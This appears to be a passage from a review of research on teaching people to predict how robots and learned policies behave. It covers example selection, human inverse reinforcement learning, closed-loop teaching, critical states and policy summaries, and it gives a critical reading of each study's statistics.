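The researchers recruited 191 people online and excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals. That left 161, or about 27 for each of six sets of examples, one chosen for the exact observer and five for the approximate ones. After watching the examples, participants faced six new situations, one for each manoeuvre. In each, they saw four possible paths, two for each available manoeuvre, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was its confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong, so random guessing with a confidence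 of 4 would average −2.

This tests prediction directly, but the score combines how often people were right with how well they knew when they were right. If two people each get three of the six answers right, one who always gives a confidence of 7 averages 0, while one who gives 7 when right and 2 when wrong averages 2.5. Penalising confident mistakes makes sense for passengers, but a higher score does not necessarily mean more correct predictions.

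The best examples came from the program that assumed people eliminate candidates and compare physical paths. People who saw them scored significantly higher than those who saw the single example chosen for an exact observer (p = 0.025). Examples chosen for most of the other approximate observers did little better than that single one. Measuring distance by physical path gave the best scores, but the differences between the three measures were only marginally significant (p = 0.07). It made no significant difference whether the modelled observer eliminated candidates or reweighted them.

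The p-value of 0.025 makes the evidence for approximate observers look stronger than it is, because the researchers picked the best of the five before comparing it with exact inference. Correcting for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.13.

The number of examples had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's scores, so the exact observer's example probably did not fail just because there was only one. But everyone in a group saw the same examples, so the groups differed in which examples they saw as well as in how many. Practice may still help, since Wise and colleagues' participants got better at predicting the predator as they practised.

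Huang and colleagues also tested whether choosing examples was better than letting people watch whatever the car happened to encounter. They recruited another 33 people, kept 28 of them, and showed them the car in eight random situations, as many as any other group had seen. People who saw the best chosen examples scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, so the result does not show that chosen and random examples were equally good.

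The comparison also depends on a single random sequence. To avoid an unusually good or bad one, the researchers generated 1,000 sequences, ranked them by how much each would teach an exact observer, and used the one in the middle. But an exact observer could work out the weights completely from that middle sequence, so at least half of the 1,000 must have tied for first. The ranking therefore shows little about how useful the sequence was to real people.

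### Showing every manoeuvre

People tended to do well on a test when they had already seen the car perform the manoeuvre the test required. When they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For instance, after watching the car merge in front of others, they tended to think it would always merge in front.

To measure this, the researchers counted the helpful examples for each test. For someone who had seen two merges in front and none behind, the count was two if the car in the test merged in front and minus two if it merged behind. The count correlated at 0.83 with people's scores. The researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern, so the correlation probably overstates how well it would predict new participants' scores.

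The vacuum cleaner from earlier shows how a true example can mislead. Suppose it loses 2 points for each metre of rug. In the first room, it would lose 8 points by crossing the rug and 6 by going round, so it goes round. In the second room, it would still lose 8 by crossing but 9 by going round, so it crosses. Someone who has seen only the first room may expect it to go round every rug, while someone who has seen both knows that the penalty is between 1 and 2.5 points per metre.

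Even an observer who reasons perfectly can make this mistake. An observer who initially thinks the penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 would give the cleaner a 50 per cent chance of crossing the rug in the second room. After seeing it go round the rug in the first room, they would lower that to 37.5 per cent, although the cleaner does cross the second rug. The participants' mistakes therefore do not prove that they were simply copying what they had seen.

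Huang and colleagues changed the program to cover every type of manoeuvre. It chooses examples as before until no further example would noticeably raise the modelled observer's belief in the true weights. It then adds the most informative examples it can find of any manoeuvre it has not yet shown. According to the program's model of the observer, these additions should make little difference.

The researchers recruited 63 more people and kept 53. Some saw the best chosen examples with the missing manoeuvres added. The others saw eight random situations selected to cover every type of manoeuvre, including merging and driving forwards with no other car in the way. Two earlier groups had seen chosen or random examples without guaranteed coverage. People who saw chosen examples with full coverage scored highest of the four groups, and significantly higher than those who saw the original random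 examples (p = 0.049). Random examples with full coverage did not significantly improve on the original random ones (p = 0.159).

Huang and colleagues conclude that the program needs both coverage and a good model of the observer. The evidence is suggestive but thin. They acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons, and correcting for just the three comparisons with the original random group would raise the p-value from 0.049 to about 0.15. They also do not report a direct comparison between the two groups with full coverage, so the observer model may add little once people have seen every manoeuvre.

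The paper also reports the overall effect of coverage as F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.18. A p of 0.07 would be right if 1.82 were a t value. Neither p value is significant by the usual standard.

The test also favoured coverage because it weighted all six manoeuvres equally. If the car nearly always merges behind others on a passenger's commute, it would matter less that they had never seen it merge in front, although a rare manoeuvre may be the one that frightens them.

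### When the program misjudges the observer

The 2019 journal version by Huang and colleagues adds a stronger model of how people learn and an analysis of what happens when the program has the wrong model of the observer. Huang's dissertation, which builds on the same work, describes both in detail.

The program assumes that passengers know which features the car weighs when choosing a path, but the researchers chose those features by hand. In simulations, observers who ignored either acceleration or turning learned much less. In half of the example situations, the path they saw was not the best one given the features they considered. This especially harmed exact observers, who permanently rule out the correct weights after seeing a single path they cannot explain.

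Observers who considered a feature that the car ignored learned as well as before. However, Huang used a lenient standard that counted them as correct whatever weight they gave the extra feature.

The simulated observers who ignored acceleration, like the human participants, learned best from examples chosen for someone who eliminates candidates and compares physical paths. Huang suggests that the participants may also have overlooked acceleration because they were watching a video. A passenger in a real car would feel the braking, so different examples might work best for them.

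The program's assumption about how readily people draw conclusions can also be wrong. Simulated observers learned almost nothing from any set of examples when they were half as ready to rule out or downgrade candidates as the program assumed. Those who were twice as ready generally learned well from the examples chosen for approximate observers. It therefore seems safer to assume a cautious observer, but if the program assumes too much caution, it will rate hardly any examples as informative.

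The method also assumes that the robot's behaviour is the best possible under a single set of weights. A network trained by imitation or reinforcement learning may not behave that way, so examples could lead people to infer consistent priorities that it does not have. For such robots, Huang instead shows people critical states, which are situations where the choice of action matters much more than usual.

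For cars that optimise a known reward, Huang suggests giving passengers a dial that runs from efficient to defensive driving. A few well-chosen examples for each setting could show passengers what that setting means before they choose.

### Inferring priorities or remembering examples

The coverage results led Huang to consider whether people also predict from memory. At a new merge, they might recall what the car did at earlier merges and expect something similar, without thinking about its priorities. Huang combined this idea with the approximate observers in a hybrid model, in which a person expects a path only if both their memory and their view of the car's priorities support it.

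Huang compared each model's predictions with participants' confidence ratings of the possible paths. The approximate observers alone correlated with these ratings at 0.34 to 0.40, memory alone at 0.40, and the hybrid versions at 0.40 to 0.61. This suggests that people use both approximate inference and memory, but Huang evaluated the hybrid on the same experiments that had inspired it. Even the best hybrid accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Choosing examples with the hybrid model and showing them to new people would be a stronger test.

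*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of reasoning more directly. One program chose examples for an observer who infers rewards, and the other for an observer who imitates, predicting each action from what the system did in similar situations.

They first tried both programs on simulated observers. Examples chosen for one kind of observer usually taught the other kind less well. Observers that inferred rewards made more accurate predictions in a grid world, where an imitator lacks important information about the layout. Observers that imitated were more accurate in a simulation of HIV treatment, where the system decides which of two drugs to give based on six measurements from the patient.

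Lage and colleagues then showed 147 people examples from these two tasks and asked them to predict what the system would do in situations they had not seen. People reasoned differently in different contexts, and matching the examples to their way of reasoning could improve their predictions. The researchers had expected people to have more trouble inferring rewards in the medical task, because the consequences of actions are harder to foresee there. Most passengers know roughly what happens when a car brakes, so driving should be closer to the grid world than to the medical task in this respect.

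People also reason differently about the same task. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught participants how two simulated robots behave and grouped them by how they reasoned. Those whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning predicted the robots best. This does not show that teaching everyone to reason that way would help, since people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to reason that way already. Narayan considers the best way to teach people a robot's policy an open question.

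More recent methods still select examples by modelling what an observer will learn from them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) proposes a fully Bayesian way to choose which situations and actions to show. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers what the observer would have expected the robot to do instead, because an example that shows only what they already expected teaches them little.

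## How can a robot adapt its examples to what a person has understood?

Huang and colleagues' program chose its driving examples in advance, so a passenger who misread the first merge saw the same later examples as one who understood it. A human teacher would notice the misunderstanding and change the lesson. To do the same, a program has to find out what a person knows and work out how much an example would add to it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have worked on both problems, mostly using small grid worlds in which people can draw the route they expect a robot to take.

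### What one example rules out

In one of these grid worlds, a robot delivers packages. It loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for entering a patch of mud. The person watching knows that steps and mud affect the score, but has to infer the penalty for mud from the robot's routes, as with the vacuum cleaner and the rug.

Suppose the robot takes two extra steps to go round one patch of mud. If w_mud and w_step are the points it receives for a patch of mud and for a step (both negative), this means that

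w_mud ≤ 2 w_step.

Mud therefore costs at least as much as two steps. In another grid, the way round a single patch takes four extra steps, and the robot drives through the mud. This time

w_mud ≥ 4 w_step,

so mud costs at most as much as four steps. The true cost, three steps, lies between the two limits.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "behaviour equivalence class" for all the reward weights that would make the robot's behaviour the best available. Each example adds inequalities like the two above, and the class shrinks as they accumulate.

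*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same researchers, describes the second grid as having two patches of mud. The example works only if the direct route crosses one of them. Crossing both would lose the robot 6 points and the detour only 4, so it would take the detour. The person would then learn only that crossing two patches loses at least as many points as taking four steps, which they could already have worked out from the first example.

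The researchers compare examples by how much of the class each one removes. Doubling every weight would not change the robot's behaviour, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each set of weights can therefore be treated as a point on a sphere, and the size of a class is the area it covers. With only two weights, for mud and steps, the sphere becomes a circle and the area an arc. The table shows the arc that remains for someone who starts knowing only that steps carry a penalty.

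| Examples seen | Possible cost of mud, in steps | Arc remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything, including a reward | 180° |
| Drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour | At most 4 | 166° |
| Takes a two-step detour | At least 2 | 27° |
| Both | Between 2 and 4 | 13° |

The four-step example leaves 92 per cent of the possibilities open for someone who has seen nothing else, but it rules out more than half of the remaining possibilities for someone who has already seen the two-step detour. A program that doesn't account for what people already know will therefore misestimate how much an example can teach them.

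### Why the most informative examples can be hard to learn from

A program that considers only the size of the class will pick the smallest set of examples that narrows it as far as possible. These examples tend to be close calls, where slightly different weights would have changed the route. Lee and colleagues tested such examples in 2021 with 54 people, who watched two or three examples in each of three tasks and then tried to draw the best route in new grids. People were right 61 per cent of the time after seeing the most informative examples, 65 per cent after moderately informative ones and 67 per cent after the least informative. These differences were not significant. People also tended to rate the most informative examples as less informative than the others.

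The researchers suspected that people could not absorb so much at once. In a second experiment, 108 people saw five examples per task, which were ordered from easy to hard, ordered from hard to easy, or all hard. Overall scores were almost the same for the three sequences. People who saw only hard examples scored 46 per cent on hard tests, compared with 34 per cent for the easy-to-hard sequence (p = 0.05), but they may simply have remembered examples that resembled the tests.

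Participants also did better on the hard tests when the example grids were uncluttered and changed as little as possible from one to the next, so that a new patch of mud stood out as the reason for a new route. They got 45 per cent right, compared with 31 per cent for people who saw cluttered and dissimilar grids, but they reported more mental effort and puzzlement. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024), the doctoral thesis that brings this work together, gives a possible reason. Participants could not replay earlier examples, and some thought they had seen the robot behave differently in the same grid. Later studies let people watch the examples again.

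In the pilot tests, people also found it hard to predict when the robot would quit immediately because finishing the task would have lost it more reward than it gained. Judging by the size of the class, these examples should have been easy. Lee suggests that people concentrate on how the robot will do a task and forget to consider whether it will do it at all.

### Choosing examples that people do not expect

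The 2021 program evaluated an example by comparing the robot's route with alternatives in which the robot took one different action and then carried on as usual. These alternatives are easy to compute, but few people would expect them. One avoids the mud at first and drives through it later, which would not make sense under any set of weights.

The program in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead compares the robot's route with the routes a person might expect. It samples weights from the range the person might believe the robot uses. For each sampled belief and each available grid, it works out the route that someone with that belief would predict. Each difference between a predicted route and the robot's real one gives an inequality on the weights. The program shows the example whose inequalities would shrink the range most, updates the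 range and repeats until no example would shrink it further.

In the delivery task, someone who has seen the two-step detour may think that the penalty for mud is extremely high and expect the robot to take the four-step detour as well. Seeing the robot drive through the mud instead corrects that belief.

The researchers recruited 216 people and removed four with unusually poor results. About half saw examples chosen this way, and the rest saw examples chosen by the 2021 method. Each person then predicted 18 routes across three tasks.

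| Outcome | Examples chosen by the 2021 method | Examples chosen to differ from expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on easy tests | 90% | 83% |
| Correct on hard tests | 37% | 44% |
| Average time per test | 2.49 seconds | 2.95 seconds |

Both differences in accuracy were significant, but they roughly cancelled out, and the new method had no significant effect on overall scores (p = 0.49). People who saw the less expected examples also reported more mental effort and replayed the examples slightly more often.

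The drop on easy tests came from those who saw mixed examples from the start. The other half of each group first learned about one trade-off at a time, for example mud against steps and then recharging against steps, before seeing all three features together. People who saw unexpected, mixed examples scored 75 per cent on easy tests, while the other three subgroups scored between 88 and 91 per cent. People who saw unexpected examples one trade-off at a time scored 91 per cent on easy tests and 45 per cent on hard ones, the highest hard-test score of the four subgroups. They also reported the most mental effort. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the subgroups, so this combination needs another test before anyone relies on it.

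Lee describes the goal as a "Goldilocks" zone, where an example is neither too easy nor too difficult given what the person currently believes. According to the thesis, the language-learning app Duolingo aims for questions that a learner has an 81 per cent chance of getting right. The 2022 program did not limit difficulty and always looked for the example that would teach the modelled person the most.

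It also never checked what anyone had learned. It assumed everyone had drawn the right conclusions from every example so far, so someone who missed the point of the first detour would still see later examples that depended on it.

### Testing people between examples

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests to the teaching and used the answers to decide what to show next. Their program works as follows:

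1. It begins a lesson on a few related facts, such as the lower and upper limits on the cost of mud, and shows examples that convey them one at a time.
2. It tests the person by asking them to draw the robot's route in a new grid, which looks different from the examples and contains distracting clutter.
3. If the answer is right, it moves on to the next lesson. If not, it shows the correct route next to the person's own.
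4. After a wrong answer, it shows a simple remedial example that targets the mistake and then gives another test.
5. If the person is wrong again, it stops showing examples and gives only tests and corrections until they answer correctly.

The last step draws on the testing effect, a finding from education research that people learn more when they spend part of the teaching time answering questions.

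To choose remedial examples, the program keeps a running estimate of what the person believes. It uses a particle filter, which represents an uncertain quantity as a large collection of guesses, or particles, each weighted by how plausible it is. Each particle is one set of reward weights that the person might believe the robot has. When the person sees an example, particles consistent with it keep their weight, and the others lose more weight the further they are from being consistent. A wrong answer shifts weight towards beliefs that could have produced it.

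The table shows a simplified version with four guesses about the penalty the person thinks the robot gives to mud. If a guess falls d steps outside the range that an example or answer allows, the program multiplies that guess's weight by e^(−d), then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The person sees the robot take the two-step detour, then drive through mud to avoid a four-step detour. In the test, they wrongly predict that the robot will take a four-step detour around a single patch of mud.

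| Believed cost of mud | At the start | After the two-step detour | After the drive through mud | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 3 steps | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 7 steps | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

After the two examples, the correct belief is the most plausible. The wrong answer makes it equally plausible that the person believes the penalty for mud is five steps, so a good remedial example would again show the robot driving through mud to avoid a long detour.

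Huang and colleagues' reweighting observer also lowers the probability of candidates that fit poorly, but its list of candidates never changes. The particle filter can replace implausible guesses with new ones close to the plausible guesses. If an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses, the program resets the filter.

### Did the tests and remedial examples help?

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people for the 2024 study and analysed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw a fixed set of examples. The second also took tests and saw corrections, and the third had the full program, which added remedial examples and further tests. Everyone learned the delivery task and a harder one, in which the robot can make a detour to pick up a skateboard that makes each later step easier. Whether the skateboard is worth fetching depends on how far away it is and how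 far the robot still has to go.

The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse a person's predicted path scores than the robot's best path. One unnecessary step in the delivery task adds about 0.21 to regret. Average regret was 0.42 with fixed examples, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full program. Only the difference between the full program and the fixed examples was significant (p = 0.027).

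Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 with the full program and 0.62 with fixed examples. Judging from the overall averages, the difference was much smaller in the delivery task, roughly 0.15 compared with 0.22. Extra teaching helps little when most people already understand a task from the examples alone.

People who had the full program did not feel they understood the robot any better than the others did (p = 0.41). In the skateboard task, people who had tests and corrections but no remedial examples rated the teaching less usable (2.64 out of 5) than people who saw only fixed examples (3.21). Several wanted more examples to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that it is frustrating to learn you have misunderstood something and then get no further help.

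The study supports the full program, but it does not show how much the particle filter contributed. The median number of examples and tests was the same in every group, but people using the full program received extra teaching if they struggled. They also practised drawing routes, which was what the final test required. Comparing the full program with a simpler one that repeated the last lesson after each mistake would show whether tracking people's beliefs leads to better examples.

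### Asking people to correct wrong behaviour

Teachers sometimes show students a wrong answer and ask them to find the mistake. Narayan tried this with the delivery and skateboard tasks, in a thesis dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026. All participants saw the same examples of the robot behaving correctly and took tests between lessons. One group drew the robot's route. Another also explained their reasoning in writing. A third saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the correct one. Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes that participants made in the 2024 study, such as cutting through mud when the way round was short.

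Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Neither writing explanations nor correcting wrong routes significantly improved people's predictions on either test, and neither significantly changed how understandable or taxing people found the teaching.

Between the two tests, the groups that wrote explanations or corrected wrong routes improved slightly, while the group that only drew routes got slightly worse. These changes did not differ significantly between groups, either in the number of correct answers (p = 0.59) or in regret (p = 0.23), yet the abstract describes the findings as suggesting better retention. With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, differences like these could easily arise by chance, but they are also too uncertain to rule out a useful benefit. Narayan estimates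 that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

In pilot sessions, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This may help explain why people in the 2024 study could learn more from corrections without feeling that they understood more.

### Do people infer priorities or copy what they saw?

All these programs assume that people infer the robot's priorities, but some people may instead imitate what they have seen. Narayan's participants wrote 363 explanations, which offer some evidence about how they reasoned. Two people sorted the explanations into categories and agreed on 78 per cent of the 72 that both read. Their agreement was moderate after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect).

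Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs. One of them thought that reaching a recharge station "would significantly increase the distance taken to get to the goal" and was not worth it. Only two mostly copied what they had been shown, including one who wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." Four mainly restated the task, three mainly described how confident or confused they felt, and one fitted none of these groups.

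Lage and colleagues found a very different pattern when people had to predict a system's choice of HIV drugs. 78 per cent described looking for similar cases, and only one person described inferring what the treatment was meant to achieve. People predicted 45 per cent of choices correctly with examples chosen for imitators, compared with 33 per cent with examples chosen for people who infer rewards. Guessing would have given 25 per cent.

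In Lage and colleagues' grid world, 27 per cent of people described inferring rewards, 15 per cent described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of examples made almost no difference to accuracy, but people who described inferring rewards got 66 per cent right, while those who described imitation got 27 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

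People may rely on imitation when a task is unfamiliar. Comments by participants in Lee and colleagues' 2021 study fit this idea. After two or three examples per task, 32 per cent of the comments suggested that people were inferring rewards, compared with 68 per cent in the experiment with five examples. But the instructions may have encouraged people to infer rewards, because they listed the features that affected the robot's score.

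Written explanations also don't always show how someone reached an answer. A person might copy a remembered route and then justify it by the rewards it earns. Still, the contrast between the medical task and the grid worlds is large enough that a teaching program should not assume everyone infers rewards. Lee and colleagues propose predicting how a person is reasoning during teaching and choosing examples to match. The particle filter in their 2024 program does not do this, because each of its guesses is a set of reward weights.

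### Letting people request examples

People can also tell a program what they want to see. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) describes an interface in which a user sets up a situation and asks what the robot would do. For instance, a user who suspects that a rescue robot always goes to the nearest task can place the robot beside a patient, with a fire further away. The robot heads for the fire because it puts out fires before collecting patients.

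Twenty-four people each learned about three simulated robots: the rescue robot, one that navigated a room with several doors and one that sorted recycling. They could see 25 moments of each robot's behaviour. A program chose all the examples for one robot, the participant requested them all for another, and for the third, the participant could combine requests with examples a program chose. Afterwards, they predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its objectives.

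People who could combine examples they requested with examples chosen by a program predicted the robots' actions better on average than people who saw only the program's examples, and about as well as people who requested every example. The largest gain was for the recycling robot, where they got 90 per cent of predictions right, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw only the program's examples. But only eight people learned about that robot in each way. Across all three robots, the teaching method had no significant effect on people's predictions (p = 0.17) or on their understanding of the robots' objectives (p = 0.22).

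The versions compared also differed in the program's method, not only in who chose the examples. When a program chose everything, it used Huang and colleagues' method, which picks one example at a time. The combined version used Qian and Unhelkar's program, which takes into account how a sequence of examples would change the person's beliefs. Better choices by the program could therefore explain some of the difference in results.

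There is clearer evidence that people like making requests. Ninety-two per cent of participants rated the requested examples as important to their learning, and three quarters wanted both kinds of example and control over the mix. One participant said that requests let them test ideas about the robot's priorities, and that unusual cases were hard to work out without requests.

Requests for examples are less useful when people do not know what to ask for. Many participants had the most trouble with the navigation robot, although it had only 400 possible situations, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. The navigation robot headed for the nearest odd-numbered door and sometimes drove backwards, which people did not expect. Someone who never suspects that the door numbers matter has no reason to request an example that would show this, so a program still needs to choose some of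 the examples.

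## Can a few key moments show whether a learned robot can be relied on?

A neural network that learned to drive by trial and error may not follow one consistent set of priorities. It may overtake well but fail to stop for pedestrians, and nobody can check what it would do in every situation. Passengers often get only a summary statistic, such as a million miles without an accident, so they cannot tell which situations the car still handles badly.

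Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people how a learned robot acts in its critical states, where the choice of action matters most. For example, a car must slow down at once if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, whereas on an empty highway it makes little difference whether the car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to the left. A person who has seen how the robot acts in critical states might refuse to use it, or might use it with a better idea of when to take over.

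### Finding the critical states

A learned policy often assigns a probability to each action instead of always choosing the same one. Under the first definition, a state is critical if the policy's choice has little randomness. Entropy measures this:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one action. With four equally likely actions, H is 1.39. If the policy picks one action 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, H is 0.17. A state counts as critical if H is below a chosen threshold.

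This definition works only for a policy that acts randomly when its choice does not matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always takes the best action, even when that action is barely better than the others, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, or randomness in the policy's actions. A car trained this way earns more reward by varying its steering on an empty road, but behind a braking vehicle, a random action would lose far more reward than the bonus adds.

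The second definition uses action values. The value of an action, written Q, is the total future reward the robot expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. A state is critical if

best Q − average Q

is above a threshold, which means that acting at random would be much worse than taking the best action.

Suppose a car has four possible actions. On an open road, their values are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. The average is 9.85, so the gap between the best value and the average is only 0.15. Behind a braking car, the values are 10, −40, −50 and −60. The average is −35, so the gap is 45.

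The researchers found the second definition more reliable, because a policy can receive the entropy bonus without varying its behaviour. For instance, if a simulator limits how sharply a car can turn, the policy can choose randomly among commands beyond the limit, which all turn the car by the same amount.

Many critical states look alike, so showing people only the most critical ones could mean showing ten nearly identical near-collisions. Huang and colleagues ran each driving policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical tenth. They clustered these 1,000 states into ten groups by similarity, which they measured using the output of the network's last hidden layer, its representation of a scene just before it selects an action. They then showed people the most critical state from each group, ten per policy.

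### Do critical states help people decide when to take over?

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to mistakes in a set of critical states. They recruited 72 people and used Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The researchers put together five sets by hand. One was correct, one left out a situation in which the paddle had to move up at once, two included a situation that was not really critical, and one showed the policy taking the wrong action. A sixth group of participants saw no critical states and learned only that the policy won 95 per cent of the time.

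People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less than people who saw the correct set. They were also less willing to use it and more likely to think it needed help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Leaving out a critical state or adding a false one did not significantly lower any of these ratings. People who saw those sets tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

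Almost half of the people who saw the correct set would also have taken control unnecessarily, in a critical situation like one they had just seen the policy handle well. Each group had only about 12 people, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

The main experiment used two neural networks that steered a simulated car along a highway. One, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed about once every 700 time steps, and the other, trained for 3,000, crashed about once every 640. The car could not brake and the surrounding traffic was slower, so some crashes were unavoidable. The crash rates were similar, but the less-trained network failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle.

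Sixty people took part, in three groups. One group saw the ten critical states for each policy, another saw each policy in random states, and the third watched each policy drive for a minute. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

Only people who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings were also higher for the better policy, but not significantly.

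Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take over from either policy. That is an improvement only in situations the car can handle. The main analysis combined all seven critical situations, so it does not show whether people chose to intervene only in those where the worse policy fails. Participants also only filled in a scale, whereas a real passenger would have to react in a moving car.

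### Choosing clips with the most at stake

A set of critical states is one kind of policy summary, which is a short selection of moments or a short text that conveys how a robot behaves overall. *From Actions to Words* (2025) covers text summaries. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) makes summaries from video clips and rates each moment by the value of the best action minus the value of the worst.

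The program runs the policy through 50 simulations and keeps a summary of five clips, replacing the least important clip whenever it finds a more important moment. Each clip lasts 40 time steps, most of them before the important moment, so that viewers can see the situation develop. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the five clips don't all show the same kind of narrow escape.

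How a program measures importance affects which moments people see. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a later variant of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. The table compares the three measures for the two earlier situations and a third, in which the road is clear but one of the four actions would steer the car into a barrier.

| Situation | Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
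|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Barrier on one side | 10, 9.9, 9.8, −60 | 17.6 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Braking car ahead | 10, −40, −50, −60 | 45 | 70 | 50 |

The original HIGHLIGHTS measure gives the barrier the same importance as the braking car, although three of the four actions at the barrier are safe. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not suit robots with many possible actions, since often one will be terrible but the robot would never consider it. There is no standard measure. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies eight works on critical states and finds that their definitions vary.

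Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Pac-Man players trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people saw summaries of two players at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

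The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best player with the worst. Many people said the best player took risks, and Amir and Amir suspect it did so mainly early in the game. Watching a robot from the start until you run out of time can therefore be worse than seeing a random sample of its behaviour.

In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random clips in all three comparisons. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker players, but the difference was not significant in the other two.

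People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, people chose more accurately between the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

### Comparing two policies in the same situation

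Separate summaries can hide the differences between two competent robots. Both summaries may show the same near-collision as the most important moment, with each robot braking in the same way, even if the two drive very differently the rest of the time. Amitai and Amir's program looks for situations in which two policies choose different actions. One policy controls the simulation while the program checks what the other would do at each step. When their actions differ, the program lets the second policy take over for a few steps, records where it ends up and returns to the point where they differed. It then repeats the whole process with the roles reversed.

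Some disagreements hardly matter, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right, so the program ranks disagreements by how different their outcomes are. It scales both policies' values to between 0 and 1, adds the two values for each final state, and takes the difference between the totals as the score. If the two values are 0.9 and 0.8 for the first final state, and 0.2 and 0.3 for the second, the totals are 1.7 and 0.5 and the score is 1.2.

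This ranking favours cases in which both policies rate the same outcome higher. Suppose instead that the first policy rates two outcomes at 0.9 and 0.3, and the second rates them at 0.2 and 0.8. Each outcome's ratings add up to 1.1, so the disagreement scores zero. The program may therefore miss situations that would show how the robots' priorities differ.

Amitai and Amir tested the summaries with 74 people and three computer players of Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best player scored about 110,000 points on average and the others 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairs, people who saw the disagreement summaries identified the better player significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. In one HIGHLIGHTS clip, the best player hopped between logs, and some people judged it indecisive. Seeing what another player would have done in the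 same place makes such a clip easier to interpret.

The results were less clear in a second study, in which 45 people compared simulated cars with different priorities, such as speed or distance from other vehicles. Disagreement summaries helped people significantly more than HIGHLIGHTS summaries for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one car only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, people who saw disagreements did slightly but not significantly worse on one question. In those clips, one car had an empty lane and drove faster, so it seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. Five clips can easily give a false impression by chance, whichever method selects them.

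The same kind of comparison can show whether an update has improved a robot. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, a program chose a new policy from a set of already trained ones, based on which agreed best with the person's corrections so far. Some of these updates made the agent worse.

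The researchers analysed the results of 280 people in four groups. One group learned only that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where they had given corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. After five updates, each person decided whether they or the agent should play a final game for a bonus.

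People who saw the most contrasting board were best at judging which policy was better across a set of 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the board on which they had corrected the agent. An agent can improve on that board and get worse on others. People who saw the same board again judged the agent's performance on it most accurately.

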